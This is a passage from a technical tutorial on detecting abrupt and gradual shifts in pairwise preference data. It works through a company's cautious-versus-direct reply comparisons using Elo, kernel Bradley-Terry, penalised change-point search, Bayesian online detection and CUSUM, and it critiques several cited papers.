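For the company, a weekly gain of 0.18 corresponds to a step of about 0.001 in log-odds. Chess uses steps of 10, 20 or 40 rating points depending on a player's experience, according to Duffield and colleagues, and 20 points is 0.115 in log-odds. If the company used 0.115, its estimates would settle within a few dozen comparisons and then fluctuate by more than eight percentage points even while preferences stayed constant. Chess players produce far fewer results than raters do, so each game has to change the ratings more.

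Duffield and colleagues say that nearly all systems for rating players ignore the correlations between scores, since tracking every correlation among thousands of players would take too much computation. Ignoring them made almost no difference in Szczecinski and Tihon's simulation with 20 players. But the company compares only two kinds of reply, always with each other, so treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty about the gap between them and raises the weekly gain from 0.18 to 0.25. With so few items, it is better to keep the full covariance or model the gap directly.

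These simplifications reduce predictive accuracy surprisingly little. On nine seasons of ice hockey, Szczecinski and Tihon got the same average prediction loss, 0.678, from Elo-style updates as from a filter with a variance for each team. Always predicting the overall frequency of home wins would have given 0.688. They attribute the small differences to noisy results, and preference data are noisy too. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) compared several rating systems on eight datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between replies from different language models. Glicko predicted better than Elo on six of the eight, but the average losses never differed by more than 0.007. On Chatbot Arena they were 0.6602 for Glicko and 0.6607 for Elo.

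Tang and colleagues also tested whether a Bradley-Terry model with fixed scores held for these eight datasets and rejected it for all of them. For most, they estimated scores from one part of the data and checked whether those scores improved predictions in the other part beyond what a Bradley-Terry model fitted there could achieve, which they should not do if the model holds. Elo still predicted well. Tang and colleagues explain this by treating Elo as online gradient descent, whose total loss stays close to that of the best Bradley-Terry model chosen in hindsight, whatever process produced the data.

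This guarantee is of limited use for studying a shock because its benchmark is a single set of scores for the whole record, which for the company is the misleading pooled share of 55%. *Matrix concentration inequalities for time-inhomogeneous Markov chains* (Zanetti, 2026) shows that Elo ratings can track changing scores if the scores change slowly enough, a condition that excludes jumps.

Elo's main drawback for the company is that it doesn't estimate variances. The company can see that the cautious reply won more often than predicted, but not whether the difference is large compared with the prediction's uncertainty.

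### Kernel smoothing without a random walk

Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, avoid specifying how scores move. To estimate the scores at time $t$, they give each comparison a weight that depends on how far it is from $t$, using a kernel such as the bell-shaped normal curve. They then count each item's weighted wins over each other item,

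$$\tilde X_{ij}(t) = \sum_{m:\ i \text{ beats } j} \frac{1}{h}\, W\!\left(\frac{t_m - t}{h}\right),$$

and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the counts. The bandwidth $h$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

Smoothing the counts over time helps with sparse data. An ordinary fit has finite, unique scores only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A single week's data may not meet this condition, but the smoothed counts are more likely to because they draw on all the weeks. In a simulation with 50 items, 50 time points and one comparison per pair at each time, Bong and colleagues' estimates placed items an average of 2.3 ranks from their true positions, compared with 3.75 for separate fits at each time.

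The method also has guarantees when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In that case no true scores exist, so Bong and colleagues measure the error against $u^*(t)$, the scores whose predictions come closest to the real probabilities at time $t$ when every pair counts equally. With enough items and comparisons, and a suitable bandwidth, the error satisfies

$$\max_i\,|\hat u_i(t) - u_i^*(t)| \le 48\,M(t)\,\big[\delta_h(t) + C h\big]$$

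with high probability. $M(t)$ grows with the spread of the scores, $C$ is a constant, and $\delta_h(t)$ measures how unevenly the comparisons are distributed over the pairs. The suitable bandwidth shrinks as data accumulate, so the second term in the bracket vanishes. The first one does not vanish unless the pairs are balanced.

The imbalance term matters for anyone looking for a shift. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but are evenly split between A and C. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three rates. When the company collects equal numbers of each pair, the best fit scores A 0.27 above C. If it then stops comparing A with C directly, the fitted gap rises to 0.81, although nobody's preferences have changed. Keeping the mix of pairs constant over time prevents this.

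The guarantee assumes that the probabilities change smoothly and at a limited rate. A jump breaks this assumption, and the kernel blurs the jump much as the Kalman smoother does. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth of three weeks, the company's estimated share is already 52% in week 18. Bong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss some changes in ranking, but they found that separate fits also missed changes and produced many false ones.

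They choose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each candidate bandwidth, they leave out one comparison at a time, fit the model to the others and compute the prediction loss on the omitted one. They then select the bandwidth with the lowest average loss. This method has the same weakness as fitting the random-walk variance to the whole series. On the company's data, it would tend to choose a bandwidth of about 1.7 weeks, a compromise between the narrow kernel needed for the jump and the very wide one needed for the constant stretches on either side.

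Leave-one-out cross-validation also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If a different group of raters works each week, a rater's other answers help to predict the one left out, so cross-validation favours a narrow bandwidth that follows the weekly changes in raters. Leaving out all of a rater's answers at once avoids this.

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, use the same kernel weights in a faster method. A marker moves at random between items, going from $i$ to $j$ more often when $j$ has a larger weighted share of wins over $i$. Each item's score is the long-run proportion of time the marker spends on it. The method needs no iterative optimisation, and when a new comparison arrives, a few matrix operations give the exact updated scores. The theory requires even smoother scores, with three continuous derivatives, so the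 method does not prevent a jump from being blurred.

### Prediction errors as a first alarm

Even when a gradual model fits the wrong curve, its prediction errors can show that an abrupt change occurred. The standardised error for a week is $e/\sqrt{S}$. If the model is right, these errors behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

In week 21, $\sqrt{S} = \sqrt{0.01221} = 0.11$, so the jump produces an expected error of $0.405/0.11 = 3.7$ standard deviations. Because the estimate lags, the next four weeks' expected errors are also positive, at about 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6 standard deviations. This run is further evidence that the model fits poorly, since independent errors would change sign about half the time. A rise of one point a week for ten weeks also produces a run of positive errors, but their expected size never exceeds about 1.8 standard deviations.

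If the company investigates whenever an error exceeds three standard deviations in either direction, it will have a false alarm about once every 370 weeks. It will have about a 75% chance of noticing the jump in week 21 and almost a 90% chance of noticing it by week 22. With a threshold of two, it would notice the jump sooner but probably have at least one false alarm in a 40-week project.

These rates depend on using the correct sampling variance. If 20 new raters arrive every week and answers by the same rater correlate at 0.1, the true variance is 0.029 instead of 0.01. An analyst who keeps using 0.01 will see an error above three standard deviations about once every 16 weeks, even when preferences haven't changed. With the correct variance, false alarms return to their proper rate, but the jump in week 21 is only 2.2 standard deviations. Before relying on the alarm, the company should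 check that the standardised errors from a quiet period have a standard deviation near 1.

Each error must also be calculated from enough comparisons. When the predicted probability is 50%, the standardised error of a single comparison is either 1 or −1, whether or not preferences have changed. Grouping comparisons by week solves this, and also grouping them by prompt type or rater shows where the errors are concentrated.

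Average prediction loss is a poor substitute for these errors. A model that predicts 50% has an average loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ per comparison regardless of how people answer, so the company's loss would not change in week 21. Over the next three months, it would fall towards 0.673 as the estimate caught up with the new share, and a team that monitored only the loss would see its model improving.

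## Locating abrupt changes in a finished dataset

The company can tell from a gradual model's prediction errors that something happened around week 21, but the model lags too much to date the change precisely. Once data collection is over, the analyst can fit a model to all 40 weeks at once, with scores that stay constant except at a few change points. The analyst then has to choose how many change points there are and where they fall.

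### The cost of a partition

From all the ways of dividing the comparisons into segments, Li and colleagues choose the partition $\mathcal{P}$ that minimises

$$\sum_{I \in \mathcal{P}} L(\hat u_I, I) + \lambda\,|\mathcal{P}|.$$

$L(\hat u_I, I)$ is the negative log-likelihood of segment $I$ under its own best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores $\hat u_I$, and it falls as the fit improves. $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of segments. Without the penalty $\lambda$, the best partition would put every comparison in its own segment. Li and colleagues also limit the size of the scores so that they stay finite in short segments.

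The company has only one pair, so a segment of $N$ comparisons with a cautious share $\hat p$ has a negative log-likelihood of $-N[\hat p \ln \hat p + (1-\hat p)\ln(1-\hat p)]$. This is 11,010.2 for a single segment with a share of 55%. Two segments at 50% and 60% total 10,929.3, which is 81 less, so the analyst should accept the split if $\lambda$ is below 81. The best further split within either stretch of 20 constant weeks would typically lower the total by only a unit or two, by fitting sampling noise.

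The penalty must lie between those two figures. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) lists the common defaults, including the Schwarz criterion, which sets the penalty at half the logarithm of the number of observations for each added parameter. If each new segment adds one score gap, the penalty is $\tfrac12 \ln 16{,}000 = 4.8$. Li and colleagues instead choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They find change points using only the odd-numbered comparisons, fit scores to the even-numbered ones within the resulting segments, and keep the $\lambda$ with the lowest loss on the even-numbered comparisons.

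### Dynamic programming on four weeks

Forty weeks allow $2^{39}$ partitions, about 550 billion, so the analyst cannot try them all. Dynamic programming avoids this by building the best partition of a long stretch from the best partitions of shorter ones. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest possible cost of weeks 1 to $t$, and $C(r+1,t)$ the cost of a single segment covering weeks $r+1$ to $t$. The last segment has to start somewhere, so

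$$F(t) = \min_{0 \le r < t}\big[F(r) + C(r+1,t) + \lambda\big], \qquad F(0)=0.$$

Suppose the company has four weeks of data with cautious shares of 51%, 49%, 61% and 59%, and sets $\lambda$ to 4. The table gives the cost of each possible start for the last segment, assuming the best partition of the earlier weeks.

| Weeks covered | Last segment starts in week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
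| 1 | **281.2** | | | |
| 1–2 | **558.5** | 562.4 | | |
| 1–3 | 832.5 | 835.7 | **830.0** | |
| 1–4 | 1,105.0 | 1,107.3 | **1,100.9** | 1,104.8 |

For instance, the entry for weeks 1–4 with a last segment starting in week 3 is the sum of the best cost of weeks 1–2 (558.5), the cost of weeks 3–4 as one segment at 60% (538.4), and the penalty. This entry is the lowest in its row, so the last segment starts in week 3. The best partition of weeks 1–2 is a single segment, so the algorithm returns one change point, between weeks 2 and 3. With a penalty above 8.1, it would have returned none.

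With 40 weeks of data grouped by week, the algorithm fits 820 segments. Li and colleagues allow a change after any comparison, which would require about 128 million fits for 16,000 comparisons. Grouping the data by day or week therefore saves a lot of computing.

Killick and colleagues reduce the work further with a method called PELT, for pruned exact linear time. It discards a possible start for the last segment as soon as

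$$F(r) + C(r+1,t) \ge F(t).$$

After week 3 in the example, starting the last segment in week 2 gives a total of $281.2 + 550.5 = 831.7$ before its penalty, already above the best total of 830.0. Splitting a segment never worsens its fit, so from then on, starting a new segment in week 4 will always give a total at least as low as continuing one that began in week 2. According to *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, a start date that meets this condition once can be dropped permanently. The search still finds the exact minimum.

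Whether the method runs in the "linear time" of its name depends on the data. Killick and colleagues prove that expected computing time grows in proportion to the number of observations if the number of changes does too, as when reading longer stretches of a genome. They warn that this may not hold when a fixed period is sampled more often, as it would be if the company bought more comparisons per week. In the worst case, the method prunes nothing and computing time grows with the square of the number of observations.

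### Searching for one change at a time

Binary segmentation is a faster but less reliable alternative. It finds the best single split of the dataset, then splits each part the same way until no split improves the fit enough. Each step fits only one change even when there are several, and changes in opposite directions can hide each other. Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection*, gives an example with 300 observations and changes at 130, 150 and 170 that partly cancel. The first step puts the split near 100 and misses all three.

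A temporary shift causes the same problem. Suppose the cautious share is 60% in weeks 20 and 21 and 50% in every other week. The best single split of the 40 weeks raises the log-likelihood by less than 1, so binary segmentation with a penalty of 5 per change stops immediately. Dynamic programming evaluates both changes together and finds them, because they raise the log-likelihood by about 15 and add only 10 in penalties.

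Fryzlewicz's remedy is to draw many random intervals, find the best split within each, and accept the strongest one if it passes a threshold. The procedure then repeats on either side of that split. In the example, an interval from week 10 to week 21 contains only the rise, and splitting it saves about 13. According to *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), the intervals don't have to be random, as long as there is a high probability that each true change is well covered by at least one interval containing no other change. A fixed set has the practical advantage of giving the same answer every time.

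### Refining the dates

After dynamic programming, Li and colleagues re-estimate each date separately. For each change, they take a window covering the last two thirds of the segment before it and the first two thirds of the segment after it. If the only change is estimated at comparison 8,000 of 16,000, the window runs from about 2,670 to 13,330. They try every split within the window, fitting one set of scores to each side, and keep the one that fits best. If the first estimates were roughly right, the window contains exactly one change, so errors in the other dates no longer matter.

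In their theory, the dating error after refinement is at most a constant times $n^2\log(Tn)/(p_{\min}^2\kappa^2)$ when raters can compare all pairs. Here $n$ is the number of items, $T$ is the total number of comparisons, $\kappa^2$ is the sum of the squared changes in the items' scores at the smallest jump, and $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the chance that the weakest item beats the strongest. The error is measured in comparisons, and the bound hardly depends on the length of the series. Collecting more comparisons per week would therefore date a change in week 21 more precisely, but extending the project by another 40 weeks would help little.

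For the company's single pair, a standard approximation for small jumps gives an average error of $3\sigma^2/\delta^2$ comparisons, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one answer and $\delta$ is the jump in the share. If the answers are independent, this is $3 \times 0.25/0.1^2 = 75$ comparisons, or a little over a day at 400 comparisons a week and almost two weeks at 40.

### How large a change has to be

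To guarantee the right number of changes, Li and colleagues need the spacing times the squared jump to exceed a threshold. When raters can compare all pairs, the condition is

$$s\,\kappa^2 \ \ge\ c_T\, p_{\min}^{-4}\, J\, n^2 \log(Tn),$$

where $s$ is the smallest number of comparisons between neighbouring changes, $J$ is the number of changes, and $c_T$ is a factor that grows without limit as $T$ does, though it may grow slowly. The threshold grows with the square of the number of items, and Li and colleagues argue that the condition is close to the best possible. With a single change in the middle, the requirement on sample size nearly matches a published bound for testing whether two sets of comparisons share the same scores, and that problem should be easier because the date is known.

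The square can be understood as two separate factors of $n$. The first arises because each item appears in a smaller fraction of the comparisons as the number of items grows. The second arises because each segment has $n-1$ free scores, and every extra score lets the model fit more noise, so the penalty has to rise with $n$ to prevent false changes.

This makes many items and few votes a difficult combination. If the company compared 100 styles of reply instead of two, its 16,000 comparisons would come to about three per pair over the whole project. An event that moves every style's score by a similar amount is still manageable, because $\kappa^2$ then grows with $n$ and the required spacing grows roughly with $n$ rather than $n^2$. An event that moves only two styles is harder, because going from 10 items to 100 then raises the required spacing a hundredfold, before counting the logarithm.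 If the company expects the event to affect caution in general, it can avoid most of this increase by giving all cautious replies a common term and looking for a change in that term alone.

Lopsided contests also raise the threshold. Halving $p_{\min}$ increases it sixteenfold, because raters who almost always choose the same item reveal little about small changes in its score. The condition leaves its constants unspecified, so it shows how the required data grow but not whether 400 comparisons a week are enough. The company can check that by running a simulation with its own numbers.

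### Large simulated changes

Li and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four settings and compared their method with a version of wild binary segmentation that uses the Bradley-Terry likelihood. For each trial, they measured the distance from every true change to the nearest estimated one, and from every estimated change to the nearest true one, and took the largest of these distances as the error. The table shows the average error over the trials. An estimated change far from any true one therefore produces a large error.

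| Items | True changes | Comparisons between changes | Mean error, penalised fit | Mean error, wild binary segmentation | Trials with the right number, penalised fit | Trials with the right number, wild binary segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 500 | 9.2 | 15.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 800 | 9.0 | 240.5 | 100 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 13.4 | 111.9 | 100 | 79 |
| 100 | 3 | 2,000 | 12.4 | 412.3 | 100 | 57 |

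Whenever the rival method got the number of changes wrong, it found too many. It used only 50 random intervals to balance accuracy against running time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its accuracy depends heavily on the number of intervals. Using more might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

The planted changes were large: they reversed the whole ranking, reversed each half of it, or exchanged the two halves. With 10 items, the log-odds for a typical pair moved by about 2 at each change, enough to turn an even split into 88 to 12, compared with 0.405 for the company's jump. An event that makes people somewhat more cautious will rarely reverse a ranking, so these results give little indication of how often the method would find a realistic shift.

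The appendix of "Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data" reports harder tests, with 20 items and 800 comparisons between changes. The method found the right number of changes in all 100 trials when each change randomly shuffled the scores of all the items, in 91 trials when it shuffled three quarters of them, and in 67 when it shuffled half. With half the items shuffled, the method missed a change in most of the 33 failures, and the mean error rose to 363 comparisons, nearly half the distance between neighbouring changes. Even shuffling half the items is a large disturbance for preference data.

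The appendix also reports results for a much simpler method, which scores each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons (the Borda count), and applies wild binary segmentation to these scores. This method found the right number of changes in at least 99 trials in every setting. With 20 items, its mean error was 5.8, compared with 9.0 for the main method, and it took half a second instead of two minutes.

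Li and colleagues object that the Borda count can miss some changes. In their example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 80% and B beats C 70%, then the rates change to 55%, 85% and 65%. Each item's average win rate stays the same, so its Borda count does too. But when raters compare all pairs equally often, fitted Bradley-Terry scores also depend only on each item's total wins, so the main method would miss this change as well. The Borda count's main weakness is that it changes with the mix of pairs compared, but it is a sensible first check for balanced data.

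### Choosing the penalty by code length

Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, avoid the tuning parameter. They use the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that would let someone store the data in the fewest bits. Storing the data takes a description of the model plus a record of whatever the model fails to predict. With $J$ changes, $d$ covariates and $T_k$ comparisons in segment $k$, the total in natural-logarithm units is

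$$\ln(J+1) + (J+1)\ln T + \sum_{k=1}^{J+1}\frac{n+d-1}{2}\ln T_k + \sum_{k=1}^{J+1} L_k.$$

The first two terms describe the number and dates of the changes, the third describes the scores, and the last is the negative log-likelihood. For the company, a second segment adds 14.5 to the description and saves 81, so the criterion accepts it. With 100 items and no covariates, dividing 4,000 comparisons into two equal segments would add about 350, again because every segment needs its own set of scores. (Han and Lee's printed formula multiplies the last term by $\log_2 e$ while taking the other logarithms to base $e$, which makes extra segments about 30% cheaper.)

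PELT searches for the change points that minimize the total cost. The cost of describing a segment's scores depends on the segment's length, so splitting a segment can increase the total. The pruning rule has to allow for this increase, so it discards fewer candidate dates.

The covariates describe the items. The score of item $i$ becomes $u_i = \alpha_i + z_i^\top\beta$, where $z_i$ holds features such as a reply's length, $\beta$ gives their effects, and $\alpha_i$ is the part the features do not explain. The $\alpha_i$ must sum to zero and be uncorrelated with every feature, which makes the split unique and only determines how much of a score to attribute to the features. This model and the ordinary one can produce exactly the same scores, so features that stay fixed within a segment cannot improve the fit there. They can help to explain a change afterwards, for example by showing that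 the effect of length rose while everything else stayed the same.

Han and Lee's simulations compare ways of setting the penalty more than they test the value of covariates. In 100 trials per setting with three changes and no covariates, their method found the right number of changes in 96–100% of trials, against 69–93% for Li and colleagues' method. With five covariates, the figures were 96–98% and 60–95%. Han and Lee attribute the advantage in the second case to the covariate information, but their explanation for the first case, that the older method needs a well-chosen tuning parameter, is the better one for both. The average change dates they report were within a few comparisons of the truth in most settings, but they averaged only the trials where the method found the right number of changes, and averaging cancels early errors against late ones.

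The paper's description of the simulation is also hard to reconcile with its results. It says that the scores in the simulation without covariates were drawn from between −0.3 and 0.3, so even the most unequal pair would split about 65 to 35. With 10 items and 400 comparisons on each side, fitting a change point at a complete reversal of such scores would typically improve the log-likelihood by about 10, but the paper's criterion requires an improvement of more than 20. The simulated scores were probably more spread out than the paper says. One row of results lists a spacing of 500 beside changes dated near 400, 800 and 1,200, which also suggests errors in the write-up.

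### Basketball and remembered history

Both papers analyse games between 24 National Basketball Association (NBA) teams from the 1980–81 season to 2015–16. Li and colleagues find seven changes and Han and Lee find nine. Five of these coincide, in the summers of 1986, 1998, 2004, 2007 and 2010. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the two analyses use the same games and nearly the same model and so would share most errors. Wild binary segmentation finds four changes in the same data, and only the one in 2007 matches the other two lists. One of its dates moved by 276 games when Li and colleagues changed the number of random intervals.

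Nobody knows when team strengths changed, or whether they stay constant for years and then jump. Both papers use basketball history to support their dates. Li and colleagues, for example, link the 1998 change to Michael Jordan's retirement and the last segment to the rise of the Golden State Warriors. But every season has a champion, and most have a famous transfer, injury or retirement, so an author who looks for a matching event after seeing the dates will nearly always find one.

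Han and Lee's account shows how loosely detected changes can be matched to events. They list Jordan's first retirement among the events that their method detected and the earlier method missed. He retired in October 1993, in the middle of a segment that runs from 1990 to 1995. The nearest detected change is in the summer of 1995, a few months after he came back.

They also report a lower loss than the earlier method, about 8,000 against 8,880. Splitting the data at more points lowers the loss on the games used for fitting even if the added changes are false, so the lower loss supports the two extra changes only if it was computed on held-out games. The paper does not specify whether it was.

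In *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition*, Lu, Shi and Tian (2025) let scores vary smoothly and look for abrupt changes in how the items are grouped by strength. They penalise the number of groups and the number of phases separately, and use dynamic programming to choose the change dates from a list fixed in advance. In simulations, their method found the right number of changes in 80–100% of trials, depending on the setting and the amount of data. A simple comparison of the groupings in neighbouring intervals almost always found too many.

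An analysis of NBA data from 2014 to 2019 found two changes, at the trade deadline of the 2015–16 season and at the end of 2016–17. It considered only trade deadlines and the breaks between seasons as possible dates, so any change it found had to fall when teams change their players. The same would happen if a model of preference data allowed changes only in weeks with major news. A short list of possible dates greatly reduces the search, but a match between a change and an event on the list is then no evidence that the event mattered. A match would be more convincing if someone had written down the expected turning points before seeing the estimated dates.

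### What the models leave out

None of these models has a term for the rater. This is harmless in basketball, because the outcome depends on the two teams, and a team that replaces its players really has changed. In preference data, a change of raters changes the fitted scores even though the replies stay the same. If the company's jump came from the swap between its 40% and 70% groups, splitting the series would improve the log-likelihood by the same 81, and both methods would report a change in scores at the end of week 20. Careless raters who favour the left-hand side could produce the same result. Slow drift also produces change points, because piecewise-constant scores can change only in jumps.

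Correlated answers also cause problems, because the likelihoods treat every comparison as independent. With 20 new raters each week and a correlation of 0.1, splits that only follow sampling noise improve the fit 2.9 times as much as they would if answers were independent. The analyst can compensate by multiplying the penalty by 2.9. For the company, this raises the description-length penalty for a second segment from 14.5 to about 42, still well below 81. Odd-even cross-validation would not help, because a rater who makes 20 comparisons in a row contributes ten to each half, so a change point that only marks a new group of raters improves the predictions in both.

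Raters' leanings are hard to add to the search. Dynamic programming works because each segment's cost depends only on the data in that segment, but a rater's leaning must stay the same across all the segments that person worked in. The analyst could estimate the leanings first and hold them fixed while searching for changes. But if that first fit assumes constant scores, any rater who worked only after the event will appear to lean strongly towards caution, and subtracting that leaning would remove much of the shift the search is meant to find.

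## Detecting changes as data arrive, and changes that reverse

Dynamic programming needs the whole series, but while data are still arriving, the company has to decide each week whether preferences have just changed, without the later weeks that would make the answer obvious. A false alarm could lead it to set aside good data, and a late one lets outdated data accumulate.

### The run length

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, estimate the run length, which is the time since the last change point. Each week, their method computes the probability of every possible run length from the data so far. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu independently worked out the same calculation.

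Let $r_t$ be the number of weeks in the current run, including week $t$, and let $y_t$ be that week's count of cautious choices. Either the old run continues or a new one begins:

$$P(r_t = r+1,\ y_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\ y_{1:t-1})\,(1-H)\,\pi_t^{(r)},$$

$$P(r_t = 1,\ y_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\ y_{1:t-1})\,H\,\pi_t^{(0)}.$$

The hazard rate $H$ is the probability that a new run begins in a given week, before that week's data are considered. The predictive probability $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the probability of the week's count given only the previous $r$ weeks. A new run has no earlier data, so $\pi_t^{(0)}$ comes from the prior alone. Dividing each result by their sum gives the probability of each run length.

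The predictive probabilities have a simple form for counts. With a uniform prior on the cautious share, a run that already contains $a$ cautious and $b$ direct choices gives $y$ cautious choices out of $n$ the probability

$$\binom{n}{y}\,\frac{B(a+y+1,\ b+n-y+1)}{B(a+1,\ b+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function.

Suppose raters pick the cautious reply exactly 200 times out of 400 in each of the first 20 weeks and 240 times in week 21. If the old run continues, $a$ and $b$ are both 4,000, and the probability of exactly 240 is 0.0000185. If a new run has begun, the uniform prior makes every count from 0 to 400 equally likely, so the probability is $1/401 = 0.00249$, about 135 times as high. With a hazard rate of 1/50, the probability of a change in week 21 is

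$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.00249}{0.02 \times 0.00249 + 0.98 \times 0.0000185} = 0.73.$$

This ignores the chance of a little over 1% that an earlier change happened within the 20 constant weeks. Including it gives 0.72.

If week 22 also has 240 cautious choices, that count has a probability of 0.029 under a run that began in week 21 and 0.000037 under a run going back to week 1. The probability of a change in week 21 therefore rises to 0.997. The company's forecast for the next week averages over the run lengths, so it is 57% after week 21 and just under 60% after week 22. The random-walk filter with the smallest variance had reached only 51.8% after the first week.

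Adams and MacKay start the run length at zero, which in their recursion means that a change falls between the latest observation and the next one. The data so far contain no information about such a change, so with a constant hazard rate the probability of a zero run length always equals that rate. An analyst who programs the method from the original paper and plots this probability will see a flat line at 1/50. A change that begins in week 21 appears as a run length of one.

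The list of possible run lengths grows by one each week. That hardly matters for 40 weeks, but for long series Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001.

### Choosing the hazard rate

*Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (2019) points out that a constant hazard rate implies that run lengths follow a geometric distribution. At a rate of 1/50 per week, the average run is 50 weeks, and the chance of no change in a 40-week project is 45%. Adams and MacKay set the rate at 1/250 for daily returns on the Dow Jones index, or about one change per trading year, and at 1/1,000 for weekly data on British coal-mining disasters. The rate can also depend on the length of the run, for example if changes tend to come at regular intervals.

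The table shows how the rate affects the company's conclusions.

| Hazard rate | Probability of a change after one week at 60% | After two weeks at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.94 | Above 0.999 |
| 1/50 | 0.73 | Above 0.999 |
| 1/200 | 0.40 | 0.998 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.12 | 0.99 |

The choice of rate matters a great deal in the first week but very little by the second, so a company that can wait a week does not need to justify an exact value.

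The prior for a new run deserves as much thought as the hazard rate. A uniform prior spreads its probability over every share from 0% to 100%, including many that nobody expects. A week at 55% is therefore less likely under a new run than under the old one, and the probability of a change falls from 2% to below 1%. If preferences have moved to 55%, the probability of a change does not pass 50% until the fifth week. A prior concentrated on shares within about ten points of the old one would detect small shifts sooner.

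The calculation above also assumes independent answers. If 20 new raters each week give correlated answers, with 2.9 times the variance of independent ones, the probability of a change is only 3% after one week at 60% and does not pass 90% until the fourth such week. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report 73% after the first week, but ordinary variation between groups of raters will also push that analyst's reported probability above 50% about once every 30 weeks.

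Opinion polls have the same problem. Tierney and Volfovsky (2023), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, model each poll's variance as sampling variance plus an extra amount that does not shrink as the sample grows. They found that models that oversimplify how preferences change produce estimates of this extra variance two to three times as large as theirs, because changes in preference are counted as polling error. The company should therefore estimate its extra variance from weeks when preferences were probably stable.

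### Using a known event date

If the company knows that a major news story broke just before week 21, it can raise the hazard rate for that week and leave it at 1/50 for the others. If it thinks the story has an even chance of changing preferences abruptly, it can set that week's rate to 1/2. Assuming independent answers, the probability of a change after one week at 60% is then 99%, compared with 73% at the usual rate.

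With correlated answers, raising the assumed rate of change increases the probability of a change from 3% to about 60%. The week's data favour a change by only 1.5 to 1, so the 60% mostly reflects the company's opinion about the story. Reporting this ratio alongside the probability lets readers apply their own prior. The company also has to choose the raised rate before looking at the data. A higher rate increases the probability of any change at that date, whatever its cause.

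### False alarms and delay

The classical alternative, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, needs no prior. The analyst specifies the distribution before the change, $f_0$, and the one to watch for, $f_1$, then updates

$$C_t = \max\!\left(0,\ C_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(y_t)}{f_0(y_t)}\right), \qquad C_0 = 0,$$

and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. For independent answers and a change from 50% to 60%, the week's contribution is $y_t\ln 1.2 + (400-y_t)\ln 0.8$. This is about −8.2 for a week at 50%, +8.1 for a week at 60%, and almost zero for a week at 55%. Because the statistic can't go below zero, a long quiet period does not build up a reserve that later evidence would first have to overcome.

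A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, he proposed in 1971 to seek the procedure with the shortest worst-case expected delay among all those whose average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen length. The review also credits him with showing that CUSUM is nearly optimal by this standard. *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025) reports that later work proved it exactly optimal when the distributions before and after the change are both known.

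When answers are independent, the company hardly faces a trade-off, because a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm only about once in 1,500 weeks and still has a 78% chance of catching the jump in week 21. The choice is harder when answers are correlated. Dividing each week's contribution by 2.9 is a reasonable correction in that case, for which the table gives approximate figures, counting week 21 as the first week of delay.

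| Threshold | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to detect the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 740 | 2.5 |

Raising the threshold $h$ from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about seven times rarer and adds less than a week to the detection delay. This is consistent with theory, in which the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with the threshold but the delay grows only in proportion to it. The delay is approximately $h/D$, where $D$ is the average contribution per week after the change (the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions), here about 2.8. Over a 40-week project, the chance of a false alarm would be about one in three with a threshold of 3 and about 5% with a threshold of 5.

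Collecting data more frequently shortens the detection delay in calendar time. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the example of a 60-sample delay, which lasts two months with daily samples and one second at 60 samples per second. Extra comparisons help the company most if they come from additional raters, because repeated answers by the same person are correlated.

The detector works best for the change it was designed for. If a CUSUM is tuned to 60% with a threshold of 5 but preferences move only to 55%, each week contributes about zero on average, and the CUSUM takes around 11 weeks to raise an alarm in the correlated case. The company should therefore set $f_1$ to the smallest change it would act on. It also needs a second CUSUM to detect falls.

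### CUSUM on football results

*Online Change-Point Detection in Categorical Time Series* (Höhle, 2010) applies CUSUM to the Bradley-Terry model and to ordered categories such as a five-grade rating. The method fits a regression to a historical period and specifies the change to watch for as a shift in the log-odds or in the scores. Each week still adds the log of a likelihood ratio to the CUSUM statistic.

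His example uses matches between six German football teams over 44 seasons. He fitted constant abilities to the seasons before 1990, then watched for a drop of 0.5 in Bayern Munich's ability, which would lower its chance of beating VfB Stuttgart at home from 74% to 64%. With a threshold of 2.681, a false alarm would occur on average once every 100 seasons. The CUSUM detected no change by 2009.

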